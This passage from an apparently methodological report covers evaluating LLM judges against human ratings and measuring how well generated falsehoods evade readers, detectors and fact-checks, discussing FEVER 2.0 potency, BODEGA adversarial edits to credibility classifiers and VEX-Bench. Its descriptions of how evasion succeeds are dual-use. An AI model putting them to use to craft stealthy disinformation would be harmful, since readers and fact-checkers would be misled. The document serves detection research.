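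Measured reliabilities vary widely. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which compared a model with people's ratings of how safe places in images looked, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. The ceiling on the model's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.74, but its actual correlation was 0.26, so most of the gap remained after the correction for noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of the nine human annotators was 0.967, so noise in their ratings could explain little of any disagreement with a machine judge.

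Most individual readers would also fall well short of the ceiling. One reader's ratings should correlate with the average of a separate panel at √(r × R). In the example with seven readers, this is 0.36, so a judge with an observed correlation of 0.45 predicts the panel's average better than another reader would. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of second-language speakers. The ceiling was 0.99, while the expected correlation for one trained rater was 0.60. A judge that is a poor replacement for a panel of readers may still be better than asking one person.

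Machine scores also correlate less with readers' ratings when the texts are too similar in quality. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a judge model and 15 people rated the quality of analogies in texts by three language models. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the people's average was 0.81 for one model's texts but only 0.50 for another's, which differed less in quality. Correlations may also be low for a collection of disinformation articles that are all competently written.

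An inconsistent judge lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image* (2026) estimates the highest observable correlation as the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If repeated scores from the judge correlate at 0.9, the ceiling in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

### What noise can't explain

Random disagreement among readers doesn't explain harsh judges, because some readers rate an article too high and others too low, and these errors cancel out on average.

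Random noise in ratings may affect a comparison of the reasons behind readers' and machine judges' scores, depending on how researchers calculate it. If they estimate how many points a rating rises for each extra point of logical rigour, noise makes the estimate less certain but not systematically smaller. If they use correlations instead, noise in readers' ratings makes every feature seem less important to readers than it is. Because machine judges' scores are usually more consistent, logic and emotion would then seem to affect those scores more than they affect readers' ratings, even if both groups gave them the same weight.

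Noise in readers' ratings also doesn't explain why judges agree so much with one another. If two judges had nothing in common except that each correlated at 0.56 with what readers really think, their scores would correlate with each other at only 0.56 × 0.56, or about 0.31. That is lower than the 0.45 that each would show with the panel of readers. Xu and colleagues instead found that judges agreed far more with one another than with readers, so their judges must share something unrelated to readers' reactions. Whatever they share makes them worse at predicting readers, but it isn't necessarily a mistake about the articles, since all the judges might correctly recognise weak evidence that readers overlook.

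Researchers also can't tell from the noise ceiling whether they asked the right people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles, written by 16 systems, that three experts and five crowd workers had rated on four qualities. The best judge's correlation with the experts' average rating ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 across the qualities, but its correlation with the crowd workers' average ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. Each worker's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.61 to 0.63, so the workers were not rating at random. The reliability of the workers' average rating was about 0.83, which put its noise ceiling at 0.91, so correcting for noise would barely change the judge's correlation with the crowd average.

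A more capable judge didn't help match crowd workers' ratings either. From the smallest judge (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. Even the experts' average ratings correlated with the workers' at only 0.01 to 0.07.

The study doesn't show why the groups differed. Both had the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries in two rounds and saw their colleagues' scores before the second. The workers' ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so the workers may have responded more to the story than to the summary. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of summary quality, but a plausibility score should capture ordinary readers' responses, including those an expert would consider irrelevant.

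### When judges agree with one another

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) studied disinformation narratives in *From Repetition to Recognition* and got results similar to those of the audit of disinformation articles. They used programs to summarise the recurring messages in a set of advertisements and a set of news articles. Two people then judged whether each of 1,041 summaries could plausibly function as a disinformation narrative. Two language models, Gemma and Qwen, answered the same question, each with four profiles, such as a fact-checker and a political scientist.

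The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always choose the same category and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. They took the majority answer of each model's four profiles and calculated kappa separately for four groups of summaries.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.50–0.58 |
| The people's majority with a model's majority | 0.53–0.64 |
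| Gemma's majority with Qwen's majority | 0.76–0.83 |

The models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the second row makes agreement look higher than it is. Two people have a majority only when they agree, so that row leaves out the summaries they disagreed on, roughly a quarter of the total. The third row also has an advantage over the first, because a majority of four answers is less noisy than one person's answer. The difference between the second and third rows is harder to dismiss, since both use majorities.

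Gemma also labeled summaries as disinformation more often than either person did, by 4 to 28 percentage points. Qwen did so for the news articles but not for the advertisements. The human judgments are limited evidence because both annotators were on the research team, and because they were asked to identify disinformation rather than report whether they believed it.

When machine judges agree with one another but correlate poorly with people, part of the apparent failure could come from unreliable human ratings. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three judge models and three people rate legal reasoning about human rights cases. For comprehensiveness, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the people, and the judges' correlations with the people's average rating were 0.16 to 0.33. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one person's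 ratings, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23, and the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with it is 0.48. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlations to between 0.33 and 0.69. The calculation is rough because alpha also falls when some people rate more strictly than others, even if they rank the reasoning in the same order.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges correlated at 0.21 on average, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

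A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two widely used judges gave almost the same answers when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased by the position of the texts.

### Coding a text and predicting a reaction

Judge models do much better when they have to identify something in the text. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judge models and five experts assessed attempts to find scientific laws against defined criteria, including whether an attempt was valid and whether it relied on memorised knowledge. Kappa between the judges and the experts' combined labels was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard machine-generated misinformation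 is to verify, also has judges apply written criteria, after calibrating them on 100 articles that people had coded.

Agreement is lower for more subjective qualities. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's on 11 subjective qualities, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's. The correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, the amount of detail, and was 0.23 for creativity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judges rated traits of language models' behaviour. Their average ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, even though the researchers had chosen samples with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations.

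One reason for the difference is that a text contains only some of the evidence for whether readers will believe it. Anyone can read a notice about the Ostley library and check whether it names a council official. But whether residents will believe the notice also depends on what they have heard about the budget and how much they trust the council, and a judge has to guess both.

Written criteria also make people more consistent. If two coders disagree about whether a notice names an official, they can reread the definition and will usually find that one of them is wrong. But residents who disagree about whether the notice is believable may all be reporting their reactions accurately. The human average is therefore noisier for reactions, which limits how closely any judge's scores can match it.

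A judge's success at coding is weak evidence that it can predict belief. In *Beyond Belief*, for example, a judge accepted some texts as credible and worth sharing and rejected others. People rated the accepted texts only 0.29 points more trustworthy than the rejected ones on a five-point scale.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the judge. Researchers collect human ratings for a sample of texts, fit a line or curve that converts the judge's scores into those ratings, and apply it to the remaining texts. For instance, adding one point to each of Judge A's scores would make them match the human ratings exactly. But a conversion that always turns higher scores into higher ratings can't change the order of the texts, so it wouldn't correct Judge B's mistakes.

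Lyu and Thompson found that recalibration largely removed mean bias, but the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. This figure understates the quality of the scores because each response had only one worker's rating. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect scorer could explain only 20% of the variation. Still, the best judge did only slightly better than a simple program that used only the words in each response. The program, trained on about 36,600 ratings, put 64.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65.8% for the judge.

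Improving one kind of agreement can also reduce another. Lyu and Thompson compared two ways of presenting responses to a judge they had trained on workers' ratings. Showing it several responses together, with examples, improved its ranking of individual responses but reduced its agreement with workers' average ratings of whole tasks and occupations. Researchers therefore have to choose a judge based on the result they will report.

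Researchers can also use the judge to supplement human ratings, by taking its average score for all the texts and adding the average difference between readers and the judge on the texts both have rated. Suppose the judge averages 3.1 on 10,000 texts. On a random sample of 500 of them, readers average 4.0 and the judge averages 3.0, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 3.1 + 1.0 = 4.1. This cancels out the judge's bias, but the estimate is much more precise than the readers' average alone only if the judge's scores track readers' ratings closely. If they explain 8.5% of the variation in readers' ratings, the gain is equivalent to at most about 9% more human ratings. Lyu and Thompson also found that the gains in precision were small at best.

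Another option is to have the judge code visible features, such as the number of sources or the strength of emotional language, and then use a statistical model fitted to human ratings to predict readers' reactions from those features. Readers' ratings would determine how much emotion and logic count. The model would apply only to readers and texts similar to those it was fitted on, and fitting it would still take many human ratings.

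A judge can also help sort texts before people look at them. In the study by Upravitelev and colleagues, some summaries fitted the topic but matched none of the known narratives shown with them. When all eight combinations of model and profile put a summary in this category, at least one person had done the same in 55% to 100% of cases. But in the largest group of summaries, all eight chose it for only 12 of the 76 that at least one person had put there. Such a filter can quickly find some good candidates, but it misses most of them.

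Using experts as the reference usually gives more consistent ratings, which judge models may match better, but it also changes what is being measured. Experts can say whether an article is accurate or well argued, but Narayanan found that their ratings predicted almost nothing about those of crowd workers. Results also depend on which expert is used. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judge models were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether AI answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, but only one was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

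Finally, researchers can report results separately for different groups of readers. The noise ceiling treats all disagreement among readers as noise, but some of it may be predictable, like the split between the Ostley council's supporters and opponents. Readers within each group may largely agree with one another, even if a mixed panel looks unreliable. Comparing the judge with each group would show which group's ratings its scores match most closely.

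Reporting results separately for each group of readers requires more readers. If an audit has seven ratings per article and only three come from the council's opponents, the noise ceiling would be 0.80 for all seven ratings but 0.65 for the opponents alone, assuming a single-reader reliability of 0.2 in both cases. To keep the ceiling at 0.80 for each of two groups, researchers would need about seven readers from each.

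All of these remedies require some human ratings. Huidrom and Belz (2025) point out in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* that researchers generally can't tell whether an LLM judge is reliable without comparing it with people, which costs the money that automatic evaluation was supposed to save. The judge saves money overall only if researchers can validate it on a sample and then use it on many more texts of the same kind.

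## Measuring stealth: passing readers, detectors and fact-checks

A check may stop a falsehood that readers would have believed before it reaches them. A statement's stealth therefore depends on which check is used and the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Suppose a falsity detector scores texts from 0 to 1 and gives the false notice about Ostley's library a 0.6. The notice passes on a website that flags only scores above 0.7, but not on one that flags everything above 0.5. A second detector might score the notice above 0.7, in which case both websites would flag it.

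### Recognising a machine and recognising a falsehood

Many detection studies test only whether a check recognises machine-written text, not whether it recognises falsehoods. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written posts about disasters, warns that confusing the two can do harm. If a platform rejected every post flagged by an authorship detector, it might silence a real victim who had used a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar.

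How well machine-written texts pass as human-written can differ greatly from how well they pass as true. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports how often people correctly judged the origin and the truth of such texts.

| Machine-written texts | Origin judged correctly | Truth judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

The false texts passed as human-written in 41.4% of judgments but as true in only 24.9%. Reporting the first figure as the share of falsehoods that readers believed would greatly overstate that share.

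Using an authorship detector to find falsehoods also changes what counts as a false alarm. Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 machine-written falsehoods, 2,000 true posts that people wrote with a language model, and 7,900 true posts that people wrote alone. If the detector flags 80% of the posts written with a model and 1% of the others, it catches 80 falsehoods but also flags 1,679 true posts, 1,600 of which were written with a model. Its false-alarm rate is 1% when it is used to detect model use and 17% when it is used to detect falsehoods.

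Credibility classifiers can also mix the question of whether a text is true with the question of whether a machine wrote it. Srba and colleagues list machine-generated text, bias and persuasion techniques among the signals that such systems may combine into one score. A true text could therefore score lower just because a machine wrote it.

### Evasion at a fixed false-alarm rate

The basic measure of stealth is the evasion rate, which needs a second number beside it:

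evasion rate = false statements that pass / all false statements

false-alarm rate = true statements flagged / all true statements

An evasion rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance. They run the detector on true statements, set the threshold so that it flags only 1% of them, and then count the false statements that pass. Studies of authorship detectors do the same with human-written and machine-written texts. For example, *AEyeDE* (2026) reports the share of machine-written texts that its detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the evasion rate.

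Many platforms need a much stricter threshold. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written text on the web, notes that a wrongly flagged person may lose a review or an account. It gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm rate. At that rate, one of the detection scores it tested missed half of the machine-written text, even after the researchers fixed a known weakness.

A looser threshold catches more machine-generated text, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling that text from human writing. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on Chinese texts co-written by people and machines, compares false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It notes that allowing more false alarms lets a detector use weaker signals but can't restore signals that the collaboration has removed.

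Researchers also have to keep the threshold fixed when they compare ordinary texts with texts altered to avoid detection. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, sets the threshold once and uses it for both. Choosing a new threshold for the altered texts would give the detector an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because a platform using the detector doesn't know in advance which texts someone has altered.

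Setting a detector's threshold for a very low false-alarm rate requires many true statements. With 1,000, a rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, so a single odd text can move the threshold. Basing the threshold on ten false alarms takes about 10,000 true statements.

Readers also have thresholds for judging a text false, but researchers can't set them. In the study above, people judged 24.9% of the false texts to be true and 34.2% of the true texts to be false. A detector that missed the same share of false texts but wrongly flagged only 1% of true ones would be far better than these readers. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, readers cautious enough to reject only 1% of the true texts would catch about 11% of the false ones, an evasion rate of 89%. This is a rough estimate because it treats everyone as one reader and assumes the curves for true and false texts are equally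 wide, but it shows that comparing evasion rates at different false-alarm rates can be very misleading.

### Why accuracy misleads

A detector's accuracy, like a reader's percentage of correct answers, depends heavily on how common falsehoods are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are generated falsehoods, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 80 falsehoods and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 items, so only about 14% of the 575 flagged items are falsehoods. The table compares this setting with a stricter one that catches half of the falsehoods with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and with a detector that never flags anything.

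| | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods caught | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Other items flagged | 495 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of flagged items that are falsehoods | 14% | 83% | – |
| Evasion rate | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The detector that flags nothing has higher accuracy than the one that catches four falsehoods in five. Which of the other two detectors is better depends on what happens to flagged items. Having a person review 575 items to find 80 falsehoods may be acceptable, but it's probably not acceptable for the platform to delete all 575 automatically, since 495 of them would be deleted wrongly.

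The 14% also depends on how common falsehoods are among the items checked. On a test set with equal numbers of false and true items, about 94% of the items the same detector flags would be false. Many benchmarks use such balanced sets, so their results can make a detector look much more trustworthy than it would be on a news feed.

### Potency: counting only valid claims

Bad test items can also inflate an evasion rate. A researcher who rewrites a false claim to test a detector may accidentally make it true or meaningless. If the detector then lets it through, the result looks like an evasion even though the claim is no longer false.

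The organisers of FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition in automated fact-checking, addressed this problem with a score called potency. Some teams built systems that checked claims against Wikipedia, and others wrote claims meant to cause errors. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels it also had to find the right evidence. Its FEVER score, f, is the share of claims for which it did everything correctly. For a team that wrote claims:

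potency = c × average of (1 − f) over all systems

Here c is the correctness rate, the share of the team's claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules. The average measures how often the systems fail, and multiplying it by c lowers the team's score if some of its claims don't meet those criteria.

Adjusting error rates for the share of claims that are correct can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues compared several automatic ways of producing claims. One set caused the highest error rate, 65.64%, but only 34% of the claims in a sample checked by people were correct. Its potency, the error rate multiplied by the share of correct claims, was therefore 22.32%. Unmodified claims from the original test set had a potency of 43.46%.

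*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports the competition's results, which show the same effect. The winning team's claims had a potency of 66.83% and another team's had 51.54%, because 85% of the winner's claims were correct, compared with 65% of the other team's. The average error rate, which is potency divided by correctness, was about 79% for the winner's claims and 80% for the other team's.

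Potency also counts true claims that a system wrongly rejected, so a potency of 67% doesn't mean that 67% of falsehoods passed as true. Each team had to submit equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims. One team was disqualified for submitting only undecidable claims, but its set still had a potency of 64.79%.

The evidence requirement also raises potency. On one group of nine claims, the systems gave the right label 43% of the time on average, but never with the right evidence, so their FEVER score was zero. A platform that acts only on the label would have counted those correct labels as successes.

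When a system labels a false claim "not enough information", it has neither refuted nor endorsed the claim, so whether the claim passed is also ambiguous. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists separate measures for this reason. One counts every incorrect verdict, another counts only verdicts that flip in the intended direction, and a third counts changes to "not enough information". Researchers studying stealth should report which of these outcomes they count as passing.

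The word "potency" is ambiguous. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) used it for the error rate on acceptable claims alone, and "adjusted potency" for that rate multiplied by the acceptance rate. The later papers call the adjusted figure "potency", so two potencies are comparable only if both include the adjustment.

### The BODEGA score: evasion without a change of meaning

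Potency relies on people to check the claims. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, replaced them with automatic measures in BODEGA, a benchmark that tests whether small changes to a text can alter a credibility classifier's decision. Each changed text gets a score from 0 to 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

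Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, so an edit that leaves the decision unchanged earns no credit. Semantic similarity is a program's estimate of how closely two sentences match in meaning, and it lowers the score of a text that no longer makes the original point. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text, and it lowers the score of changes that a reader could easily see. The final result is the average score over all the texts in the test, including zeros.

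One method of changing texts altered the classifiers' decisions on 82% of news articles, but it changed the articles so much that the classifiers were in effect judging different ones. Its average semantic similarity was 0.09 and its character similarity was 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounded to zero. Without the similarity factors, the method would have seemed very good at evading detection.

Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of four tasks. Of these 80 texts, 82.5% kept their meaning well enough to count as real evasions. One partisan news article, five factual claims and eight rumours failed, but none of the propaganda sentences did. Since these were the best-scoring texts, lower-scoring ones probably did worse.

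A later competition revealed a more serious problem. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, ranked six teams by BODEGA score and then had people examine 100 successful evasions by each team on the fact-checking task. The table lists the teams by their scores on that task. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how often a team changed the decision while keeping the meaning.

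| BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Evasions that kept their meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest scores did worst when people judged the meaning. The team in the second row won the competition overall, and the team in the last row finished last. The organisers chose fact-checking for this test because it is the hardest task for automatic measures, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks. The human judgments were only moderately consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 between the first two annotators, half of whom were competitors. But disagreement of that size can't explain the difference between 7% and 99%.

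A tiny edit can change a factual claim while both similarity measures stay high. Changing "Ostley's library opened in 1990" to say 1991 alters one character and leaves nearly all the words the same, but the new claim may have a different truth value. Conversely, the character factor gives a low score to a complete rewording that keeps the meaning, even though readers who never saw the original wouldn't notice anything odd.

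The score also leaves out several things that matter for stealth. It doesn't test whether readers would find the changed text suspicious, as the competition's organisers acknowledge. The classifiers typically flag any text for which their output is above 0.5, whatever false-alarm rate that produces, so a classifier that flags text readily may look more robust than one that flags less. One version of the test counts any change of decision, even when the classifier switches to rejecting a true text. The other counts only non-credible texts that the classifier originally caught, which is closer to measuring stealth but omits those that passed without any change. If a classifier misses 20% of falsehoods to begin with, and changed versions of half the rest get through, the total evasion rate is 60%.

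A model that does well on ordinary texts may not do well on BODEGA. On the fact-checking task, the largest language model that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion tested was more accurate than BERT, a much smaller and older model. But the best attack on it scored 0.52 on BODEGA, compared with 0.41 for the best attack on BERT. Similarly, in FEVER 2.0, the system with the best ordinary FEVER score, 68.46%, did slightly worse on the other teams' claims than one that had scored 57.36%.

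Neither potency nor the BODEGA score works for every generated falsehood. BODEGA compares a text with its original, but a language model asked to write a new article may not start from one. Someone then has to determine whether the article is false, a laborious step that similarity measures avoid.

### VEX-Bench and the burden on fact-checkers

A falsehood can pass a human fact-check simply because nobody has time to look at it. If a fact-checking desk examines one falsehood in ten and recognises 95% of those, 90.5% still pass. A falsehood can also take up time the desk could have spent on others. *VEX-Bench*, published in September 2026, tries to measure this burden.

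The researchers chose 60 topics from recent news, ten in each of six fields such as health and finance. They had seven language models write articles on each topic using seven generation methods. In one task the model invented an article, and in the other it rewrote a true article to make it misleading. This gave 7 × 7 × 60 × 2 = 5,880 attempts, some of which produced refusals or unusable output. A judge model rated each usable article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

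| Dimension | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Pure opinion | Many specific claims that evidence could refute |
| Harm significance | No likely harm if people believe it | Severe, widespread or irreversible harm |
| Source credibility | Unknown outlet, no real institutions cited | Authoritative outlet, many named institutions |
| Imposter legitimacy | Obvious imitation of journalism | Indistinguishable from real journalism |
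| Verification cost | Takes less than a minute to debunk | Several claims need experts, and some may be unverifiable |

The ratings describe how an article looks to someone deciding what to check, before any checking. The VEX score combines them with two other rates, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

VEX = success rate × non-refusal rate × average of the dimensions

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce an article in the required format, and the non-refusal rate is the share that the model doesn't refuse. The standard score averages all five dimensions. Since organisations have different priorities, the researchers also calculated the score for every other combination of dimensions, bringing the total to 31.

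To validate the judge model, two members of the research team rated 100 articles without searching the web or knowing which model had written them. The team used 50 of these articles to adjust the judge's instructions and the other 50 to test it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, treating 0.667 as tentatively acceptable and 0.8 as reliable. The main judge, GPT-5.2, reached at least 0.667 with the human raters on every dimension. Agreement was highest for source credibility, where alpha exceeded 0.8 both between the two raters and between each of them and the judge. Two other judge models agreed slightly less with the raters.

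This validation is more thorough than many judge models get, and testing on separate articles guards against instructions that work only on the examples used to tune them. It shows that the judge applies the rubric as two researchers do, but not that fact-checkers would pick the same articles or find them as hard to check.

### Credible sources and unsupported claims

The researchers also had a fact-checking agent, a language model with web search, look for evidence about the articles' claims. Source credibility was largely independent of how many claims had support. For example, the invented articles from two of the seven methods had nearly the same average source credibility (79.2 and 79.7 out of 100), but the agent found support for 53.1% of the claims in the first group and only 9.5% in the second.

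The ratings rose with the share of named people and organisations that were real. In the invented articles, most of the institutions were real, but most of the people and nearly all of the contact details were not. A real institution's name makes an article look better sourced, but it is no evidence that the institution said what the article attributes to it, so confirming only that the institution exists does little to verify the article.

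These comparisons use averages for groups of articles, so they may not hold for every article. They also rely on the agent, which could search only public web pages, so a claim it couldn't support isn't necessarily false.

The agent's results reveal a gap in the VEX score, which has no equivalent of the correctness rate in potency. With one method, GPT-5.4 wrote articles that were supposed to be invented, but the agent found support for 98% of their claims. These articles still received a VEX score of 39.5 out of 100, though they could have been mostly accurate rather than misleading.

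### Similar names for different measures

VEX-Bench criticises earlier rubrics for using similar names for different things, and compares its own rubric with that of JailNewsBench, another benchmark for machine-written fake news. JailNewsBench's "verifiability" rating depends on what is needed to verify the claim that is hardest to verify, such as common sense, a primary source or an expert, whereas VEX-Bench's "checkability" rating depends on how many specific claims the article makes.

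Suppose a notice about the Ostley library lists ten dates and sums of money, all recorded in the council's public minutes. Its checkability is high because it makes many definite claims, but even the hardest claim can be checked against a public document. VEX-Bench's verification cost covers the effort of checking all ten. A researcher who treated the three ratings as interchangeable could conclude that the notice is both easy and hard to check.

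The rubrics also treat tone differently. JailNewsBench has separate ratings for subjective and inflammatory writing, and these tended to be higher when imposter legitimacy was lower. Overall, the correlations between the two rubrics were weak to moderate. This supports the argument that they measure different things, but doesn't show which better reflects what fact-checkers face.

VEX-Bench's overall score is also easy to misread, because only one of its five dimensions directly concerns how hard an article is to check. Harm affects how urgent a check is, and high checkability can make an article easier to refute. A dangerous claim that a checker could disprove in a minute might therefore score as high as a less harmful one that would take days to disprove.

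### What multiplication hides

Multiplying the dimensions by the two rates mixes a model's willingness to write misinformation with the difficulty of the text it writes. The effect is large, for example with two of the seven methods on the task of inventing articles.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.1% | 99.5% |
| Non-refusal rate | 47.1% | 99.5% |
| Average of the five dimensions | 76.0 | 69.7 |
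| VEX score | 27.7 | 69.0 |

The first method's articles had the highest average rating of all seven, but its VEX score is less than half the second method's. The VEX scores would therefore mislead someone who wants to know which articles would burden fact-checkers most. Trying all 31 combinations of dimensions doesn't solve this, because the score multiplies every combination by the same two rates.

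The formula also seems to count refusals twice. A model that refuses usually doesn't produce an article in the right format either, so one refusal lowers both the success rate and the non-refusal rate. With one method, both rates were 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably reflecting the same seven articles from 60 attempts. Those articles had an average rating of 75.7, but the VEX score was only 1.0. Counting the refusals once would give 8.9.

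Multiplying the components makes sense for estimating how much burdensome text a fixed number of attempts would produce. But if it is easy to make more attempts, a low success rate may do little to limit the total. It would be clearer to report separately how often a model writes an article, how much of that article is false, and how hard it is to check. VEX-Bench publishes these components, so readers can make most of this comparison themselves.

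### The cost of checking

VEX-Bench also estimated that an article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents for the agent to check, about 12 times as much. This ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. Web searches accounted for roughly two thirds of the cost of checking.

| | Generating an article | Checking it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
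| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |

Most of this range comes from differences in the generating models' prices. Gemini's articles cost about 33 times as much to write as Grok's, while Grok's cost only 1.4 times as much to check as Gemini's. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean a model's falsehoods are especially hard to check, and the ratio would change whenever a company changed its prices.

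The judge's ratings of verification cost don't closely match the agent's actual costs either. The method with the highest ratings on both tasks produced articles that cost 17.40 cents to check, slightly below average. The most expensive articles to check, at 23.00 cents, came from a method that ranked third on one task and fourth on the other. This is possibly because the agent can't consult experts or private records, so it may give up after spending little on a claim that would take a person days to settle.

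For the same reason, the agent's 18 cents is the cost of a first automated search, not of a human fact-check. Some claims would still need a person after that search. A rating of 3 for verification cost already means hours of research or specialist reading, and an hour of a professional's time costs far more than the agent's whole check.

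## Are more plausible falsehoods harder to detect?

In the Norwegian experiment described earlier, Americans rated AI-generated disinformation as more credible than disinformation written by people. Jære infers that AI-generated disinformation may also be harder to detect. The reasoning is that a detector, human or automatic, looks for signs that a statement is false, and a more plausible falsehood should show fewer of them.

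A more plausible falsehood should be harder to detect if the detector uses the same signs as whoever scored its plausibility. Some detectors do, but others use patterns in the wording that readers don't notice, documents outside the text, or records of who posted it.

| Detector | What it has that the plausibility scorer lacks | Does higher plausibility make detection harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reader | Nothing | Yes, almost by definition |
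| Text-only falsity detector | Nothing, though it may weigh the words differently | Usually |
| Authorship detector | Statistical patterns in the wording | Not necessarily |
| Falsity detector with evidence | Documents and search results | It depends on what the statement claims |
| Check on accounts or provenance | Records of who posted or made the item | Not directly |

### Detectors that see only the text

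If a false statement's plausibility score is the share of readers who call it true, its evasion rate among those readers is the same number. For example, if 60% of readers say it is true that Ostley will charge for its library, the claim's plausibility score and evasion rate are both 60%, and a study that reported them as two findings would be reporting the same measurement twice.

How plausible readers find a falsehood is less closely tied to whether it escapes a text-only falsity detector, because a program can rank the same articles differently from readers. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase false political stories written by people, rewrite them, or expand their opening sentences into new articles. Ten people recruited online judged whether each story was factual, using only the text. GPT-4 made the same judgment about stories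 of each kind.

| False stories | Caught by readers | Caught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT | 21.4% | 22.0% |

The four kinds of story ranked in the same order of difficulty for readers and GPT-4, and all ten readers caught a smaller share of the expanded stories than of the human-written ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it caught 62.6% of the human-written stories and 41.6% of the expanded ones, a gap only slightly smaller than without such reasoning. The pattern did not hold for celebrity news, where GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning caught 3.8% of the human-written falsehoods and about 5% of ChatGPT's versions.

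The test included no true stories, so it can't measure how often readers mistake true stories for false ones (the false-alarm rate). The same ten people judged every kind of story, so differences in caution between readers can't explain the results. But ChatGPT's rewriting might make both true and false stories look more trustworthy without making readers worse at telling them apart.

More recently, Wang and colleagues also gave their stories to language models, which caught roughly 60% of the false ones, about the same share as readers had. But the models were about 68% more effective than people at recognising real stories. Evasion rates cover only the false stories, so the true ones are needed to reveal this difference.

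Chen and Shu also tested news stories that ChatGPT made up without being given a false claim to work from. Readers caught 9.6% of these and GPT-4 caught 10.0%. The errors were in details such as dates, names and numbers.

### A limit on text-only detection

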